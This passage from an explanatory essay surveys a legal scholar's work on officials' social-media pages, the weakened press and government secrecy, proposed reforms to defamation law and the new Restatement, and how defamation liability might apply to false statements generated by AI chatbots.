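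The Supreme Court considered a version of that question in *Lindke v. Freed* (2024). James Freed, the city manager of Port Huron, Michigan, posted about both his family and city business on his Facebook page. During the pandemic he deleted critical comments by a resident, Kevin Lindke, and then blocked him. The Court held unanimously that Freed had acted for the government only if he had actual authority to speak for the city on the matter in question and claimed to use that authority in the post.

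Suppose a mayor announces a road closure and deletes a comment calling the plan a waste of money. Lidsky's proposal would prohibit the deletion on the city's page, because the comment criticizes the government and does not abuse a private person. The result under *Lindke* is likely to be the same if the mayor speaks for the city about roads and made the announcement in that role, although a court would still have to decide what kind of forum the comments were. If the mayor was only sharing an opinion on a personal page, the critic has no First Amendment claim.

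The two tests therefore address different questions, and a court could use both, but their approaches conflict. Lidsky wanted a simple presumption that officials could not avoid with a disclaimer. *Lindke* requires courts to examine individual posts closely, and the Court wrote that labeling a page as personal would create a strong presumption that it was, though not for official business conducted there. Blocking a critic is riskier than deleting comments under *Lindke*, because it keeps the critic away from every post, including any official ones.

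### A weaker press

A comment section lets citizens respond to government statements, but it does little to uncover information that officials want to hide. In *Nobody's Fools*, Lidsky described an independent press as the main check on officials' power to shape public debate, and noted that the decline of newspapers was reducing the money for investigations. Her later article with Christina Koningisor is about what that decline means for the law.

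In *First Amendment Disequilibrium*, Koningisor and Lidsky argued that courts and legislatures in the 1960s and 1970s built the law on government secrecy around the beliefs that the press was strong enough to dig out information and defend itself, and that various checks limited how much the executive branch could hide. Koningisor and Lidsky used "executive" to mean officials at every level, including governors and local police. If both beliefs were true, judges could leave the press and the executive to contest access to information between themselves. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an equilibrium.

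Their leading example is *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), which is taught in media law courses. (Besides *Mass Media Law*, Lidsky co-wrote a casebook on free speech, *The First Amendment: Cases and Theory*.) Earl Caldwell, a *New York Times* reporter who covered the Black Panthers, had refused to give the FBI information about them. He also refused a prosecutor's order to testify before a grand jury, arguing that the First Amendment protected his confidential sources. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against him and other reporters. Justice Byron White wrote that the press had flourished for two centuries without such a privilege and was "far from helpless to protect itself".

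Koningisor and Lidsky argued that this is no longer true, especially outside the national media. Newspapers have lost staff, expertise and public trust, and about 1,800 American communities that once had local news now have none. They cited one study linking newspaper closures to more polarized voting and another linking them to higher pay for top local officials. Many of the checks on executive secrecy that followed the Vietnam War and Watergate have also weakened. Some national outlets still uncover secrets, as the *New York Times* did in 2021 with Pentagon records on civilian deaths from airstrikes, but few local papers could afford work on that scale.

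Koningisor and Lidsky themselves considered the most damaging objection, that the balance was a fiction from the start. They cited the political scientist Jonathan Ladd, who found that America had no independent, powerful and widely respected press before the twentieth century. If so, White's reference to two centuries of flourishing is misleading, and there may be no normal state of affairs to restore. Even then, a legal doctrine that depends on a strong press is no easier to defend if the press was strong for only a few decades.

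They recommended both strengthening the press so that it can oversee government and changing the law to limit the damage from the decline of the press. Both approaches have difficulties. A reporter's privilege requires someone to decide who counts as a reporter, a problem that troubled White in 1972 and is harder now that anyone can publish online. Public funding could make news outlets depend on the officials they cover. In 2010 Lidsky had given an example of how such money can be misused: the George W. Bush administration paid a journalist to promote its education policy.

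## Revising defamation law for the internet and AI

Koningisor and Lidsky treated the decline of the press as a reason to strengthen the press. Justice Neil Gorsuch has drawn almost the opposite conclusion from that decline, and he and Justice Clarence Thomas have urged the Supreme Court to reconsider *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the source of the actual malice rule. In *Cheap Speech and the Gordian Knot of Defamation Reform* (2023), Lidsky replied that defamation law needs reform, but that simply removing the rule would help powerful people punish their critics.

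### The case against *Sullivan*

Thomas objects mainly on historical grounds. He first raised the objection in 2019, when the Court declined to hear a suit by a woman whom Bill Cosby had accused of lying about a sexual assault. He believes nothing in the text or history of the Constitution supports the actual malice rule. Lidsky thought his history was poor, especially his reliance on an old English action that protected nobles from criticism. She said the argument would convince only people who want to keep free speech protection as it was in 1791, when the states ratified the First Amendment, or in 1868, when they ratified the Fourteenth.

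In a 2021 dissent, Gorsuch argued that the news media had changed. Major outlets once had the money and a commercial reason to check their stories, he reasoned, but now anyone can publish to the world, and false stories cost almost nothing to make and spread better than true ones. He concluded that the actual malice rule may have made sense when there were other safeguards against falsehood, but now subsidizes it. He also worried that as audiences split into smaller groups, more victims of false stories are well known to one of those groups, and courts may then call them public figures and require them to prove actual malice.

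Some conservative writers want the Court to overrule *Sullivan*. The Claremont Institute's *Rethinking Libel, Defamation, and Press Accountability* calls for a return to the older law, under which the threat of liability restrained journalists. In *Sullivan's Reckoning*, Foley and Pinkert partly blame the decision for the decline of civil discourse, which they link to political violence. They acknowledge cultural causes too, and a rule from 1964 cannot by itself explain a recent decline.

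The worry that *Sullivan* makes the press careless goes back decades and extends beyond conservatives. David Anderson, Lidsky's former teacher and co-author, argued about thirty years ago that the decision made it safer to publish scandal about public figures. Around the same time, Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now a Supreme Court justice, asked whether it had made the press more arrogant.

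### Why Lidsky would keep the rule

Lidsky accepted much of Gorsuch's criticism of defamation law. She agreed that lower courts had stretched the category of public figures to cover almost anyone involved in public life, and that the law does a poor job of repairing reputations.

Her example was Sarah Palin's suit against the *New York Times*. A 2017 editorial had wrongly linked Palin's political website to the 2011 shooting of Congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords, and the paper published a correction within hours. Because Palin had to prove actual malice, the trial was mostly about how the editors had made the mistake. She lost in 2022 and again in a 2025 retrial. Many plaintiffs want a court to declare that an accusation was false, but a libel trial is not designed to do that.

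Lidsky denied, however, that the rule gives the press immunity, and pointed to several large verdicts and settlements. She was also puzzled by Gorsuch's claim that the rule rewards publishing without checking, because evidence of careful checking helps a defendant win. But Gorsuch has a point, because a publisher who never looks into a story may never come to doubt it.

Lidsky also did not expect more lawsuits to do much about disinformation. Libel law covers only falsehoods that harm the reputation of a particular person or organization, so it does not apply to a false claim about a vaccine or a war. Lawsuits in American courts are also unlikely to deter foreign governments and committed conspiracy theorists.

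Lidsky worried most about who would take advantage of an easier rule. The John Doe suits had shown that defending against even a weak claim is expensive, so a rich person can punish a critic just by suing. The actual malice rule at least gives the critic a good chance of winning. Without it, a newspaper that made a careless but honest mistake about a governor could lose in court, and a paper with little money might avoid the story. She argued that a press already poor and unpopular would be an easy target.

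State legislatures have dealt with part of this problem. The scholars George Pring and Penelope Canan documented suits by real estate developers and other powerful local interests against citizens who had criticized them, for instance at zoning meetings. More than half the states responded with laws that help defendants end meritless suits early, and some of these laws also let them recover their legal fees.

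Lidsky wanted to revise the common law, the constitutional rules and the statutes together. She wanted to simplify the law and reconsider presumed damages, which juries can award without proof of actual harm and which sometimes produce enormous windfalls. In exchange, plaintiffs would get better ways to clear their names. She later suggested declaratory judgments, in which a court rules on a dispute without awarding damages. She also wanted the law to reward journalists who follow professional standards and to deter people from using libel suits to bully others.

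This is only an outline, and no single institution has the power to carry out all of it. State courts control the common law, legislatures control the statutes, and the Supreme Court controls the constitutional rules. Plaintiffs or defendants could therefore easily get the changes that favor them without the changes that favor the other side.

### Libel law and trust in the press

In a 2024 essay on the crumbling legitimacy of the press, Lidsky used recent cases to cast doubt on the related claim that the press would regain public trust if it were easier to sue. The essay later became a book chapter.

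Dominion, a maker of voting machines, sued Fox News over false claims that its machines rigged the 2020 presidential election. Internal messages showed that many Fox executives and hosts doubted the claims. Fox settled for $787.5 million in 2023, yet a year later it had more prime-time viewers than its two main cable competitors combined. Donald Trump promised to keep repeating his accusations against the writer E. Jean Carroll, even after juries awarded her almost $90 million. Lidsky also drew a comparison with Britain, where libel law is harder on the press but people do not trust the press much more than Americans trust theirs.

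A few famous cases cannot show how libel law affects ordinary reporting, and the British comparison leaves out many other influences on trust. But the cases suggest that libel law has little effect on speakers whose audiences do not mind their falsehoods. A small newspaper has more to fear, because the cost of defending one suit could ruin it.

### The new Restatement

Lidsky was already working on the common law part of her program when she wrote these articles. The American Law Institute is a private association of judges, lawyers and scholars. In *Strengthening the Institutions We Share*, Jefferson (2026) said when he became its president that it had worked for more than a century to clarify and improve the law. Its last Restatement of defamation law dates from 1977, when few people owned a computer.

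A Restatement needs the approval of the American Law Institute's council and members. Lidsky and Robert Post wrote five preliminary drafts between 2021 and 2025, according to UF Law. On May 20, 2026, the members approved Tentative Draft No. 1, which contains sections 1 to 14 and covers what a plaintiff must show, from publication to the defendant's fault. The approval was subject to amendments from the meeting and later editing, but the Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* states that lawyers may already cite the draft as the Institute's position. Sections 15 to 20 are due in March 2027.

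The draft deals only with common law. Post told The ALI Adviser, the Institute's blog, that he and Lidsky do not address constitutional requirements, so a senator who sues for defamation will still have to prove actual malice. This makes the project more manageable but limits what it can achieve. Post acknowledged that courts often fail to separate common law from constitutional law, and Lidsky had argued in 2023 that the constitutional rules left states little room to protect reputations more.

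### Merging libel and slander

The 1977 Restatement kept libel and slander apart, though its drafters would have preferred not to. Traditionally, a person suing for slander had to prove an out-of-pocket loss unless the statement alleged a serious crime, a "loathsome" disease, unfitness for one's work, or sexual misconduct. A person suing for libel usually did not have to prove any loss.

Suppose a woman falsely tells a neighbor that a retired man refused to visit his dying mother. To win a defamation suit, he has to show that the statement cost him money if she said it aloud, but usually not if she sent it as a text message.

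Section 1 of the new draft replaces libel and slander with a single tort of defamation. The reasons appear in comment g, which The ALI Adviser published before the vote. In 1670 an English judge held that writing something down showed more malice than saying it, and courts later added that written words do more lasting harm. Neither argument was ever reliable, since a speaker could address a crowd while a letter might have only one reader. The internet has made both much weaker, because people write posts on impulse and can reach a mass audience as easily with speech as with text.

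The old rule protected people who made a thoughtless remark in conversation. According to Comment g, plaintiffs now have to prove fault, which protects speakers who could not reasonably have foreseen that their words were false or how others would understand them. This protection is only partial, because a careless remark that cost nobody any money may now lead to a lawsuit that the old rule would have blocked.

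The change also goes further than most courts have. Lidsky counted eight states that had explicitly abandoned the distinction, plus Louisiana, which never adopted it. How much plaintiffs gain will depend partly on the damages they can recover without proving harm. Lidsky and Jordan Armga are writing about such damages in "Presumed Damages Reconsidered", due in 2027.

### A new rule for distributors

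The draft also changes the rule for distributors, such as bookstores and libraries. Under the 1977 Restatement, a distributor was liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory, because no bookseller can check every book in the store. Post described this to The ALI Adviser as a "notice and takedown" rule, under which a library that was told a book was defamatory had to take it off the shelf or be willing to defend a lawsuit.

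Such a rule gives complainants a lot of power, because a library has little reason to pay for a trial over someone else's book, even if the book is accurate. The rule's legal basis may also have been weak. Lidsky noted that Benjamin Zipursky, another law professor, had questioned whether the rule accurately stated the law in 1977, since most of the cases behind it predated the first Restatement.

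The distinction between publishers and distributors gave early internet companies a legal reason to do less about abuse. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, an online service that exercised little control over its content, as a distributor. In 1995 a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, largely because it moderated its message boards. Congress responded with Section 230, which removed both publisher and distributor liability. Lidsky thought it debatable whether the protection needed to cover distributor liability, because most of the world applies notice and takedown to companies such as Google and Facebook.

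Section 4 of the draft, "Publication by Distributors", replaces the 1977 rule. Post said the change was meant to allow for new modes of communication. He also stressed that, in the legal sense, nobody publishes a defamatory statement without actually knowing what it says.

Section 4 will make little difference to social media companies as long as Section 230 protects them. But if Congress or the Supreme Court narrowed that protection, courts would need a common law rule for platforms, and the Restatement would be an obvious place to look.

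### *Sack on Defamation*

The Restatement leaves out constitutional law, so defamation lawyers also need a guide that combines constitutional law, common law and statutes. Lidsky is now responsible for one of these too, *Sack on Defamation*, which she took over from Robert Sack, a federal appeals judge. UF Law lists updates for 2025 and 2026, and a full revision, *Lidsky on Defamation*, is due in 2028. Its subtitle will still begin with "Libel, Slander", which makes sense while most states distinguish between the two.

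She has also drafted an article on presidents, the press and the use of defamation law as a weapon, in which she returns to her concern about powerful plaintiffs.

### False statements by AI

Lidsky has also proposed treating some AI companies as distributors. In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) argued that AI models will always produce some hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and that these are sometimes desirable. *Sullivan* protects honest mistakes about public officials because people would say less if they feared liability for any error. Lidsky and Daves wanted similar "breathing space" for AI.

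In return, companies would have to warn users how common hallucinations are and what risks they carry, and keep search records for a limited time to help plaintiffs prove harm to their reputations. A chatbot often gives its answer to one person in private, so without records a victim may not be able to find out who saw it.

A company that met both duties would count as a distributor. Users who carelessly spread a false answer could be liable, much like journalists who repeat a claim from an unreliable source. In the National Constitution Center's recorded discussion *Artificial Intelligence, Defamation, and New Speech Frontiers* (2023), Lidsky had similarly said that a journalist who relied on ChatGPT without verifying its answers might even be guilty of actual malice. She also compared a chatbot that often makes things up to a defective product, and thought the industry should bear some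 of the cost, but wanted to leave companies room to improve.

The comparison with distributors is awkward. If a bookstore is not liable for a libelous book, the victim can still sue the author. A hallucination has no other author, so if the company is protected and the user does not repeat it, the victim may have no one to sue.

Eugene Volokh, the other guest in that discussion, is a law professor who founded the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He argued that a company should face liability if it learns that its model is making a particular false accusation and does nothing. The company would not have to retrain the model, because it could add a filter that checks the output and removes the accusation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. Volokh would also let some private people sue over negligent design.

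Volokh does not think warnings solve the problem. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* argues that a disclaimer cannot work as a contractual waiver, even if users give up their own rights, because the person the chatbot defames has usually agreed to nothing. But Volokh takes seriously the argument that AI is a useful first step in research, and that users should check what it tells them before acting on it.

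How much the two proposals differ depends on what distributors must do after a complaint. Under the 1977 rule, a distributor with notice can be liable, which would put an AI company in roughly the position Volokh wants. A more protective rule could excuse a company that ignored the complaint.

The first major ruling, *Walters v. OpenAI*, came from a Georgia court in May 2025. ChatGPT had told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that the radio host Mark Walters faced accusations of embezzlement, but it had made the accusations up. OpenAI won without a trial on three separate grounds, according to the media law blog Inforrm (2026). A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not proved fault, and he had no damages to recover. Riehl had seen several warnings and realized that the answer was false, so the case offers little guidance on what happens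 when a reader believes a chatbot.

In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a stronger claim, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI invented crimes and other misconduct by him. He says he complained to Google several times, including twice to its legal department shortly before the AI gave the answers he is suing over. Adams held that ignoring these notices could be evidence of actual malice, which is close to Volokh's theory. She postponed ruling on Google's disclaimers because the court did not yet know what users had seen.

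Starbuck could still lose despite the ruling. Adams had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true, and the Hoover Institution (2026) described Delaware's rules at this stage as unusually permissive. It is also unclear how many people saw the accusations. Starbuck's figure of 2,843,917 users comes from Google's AI, which he accuses of making things up. Search records of the kind Lidsky and Daves proposed could provide better evidence.
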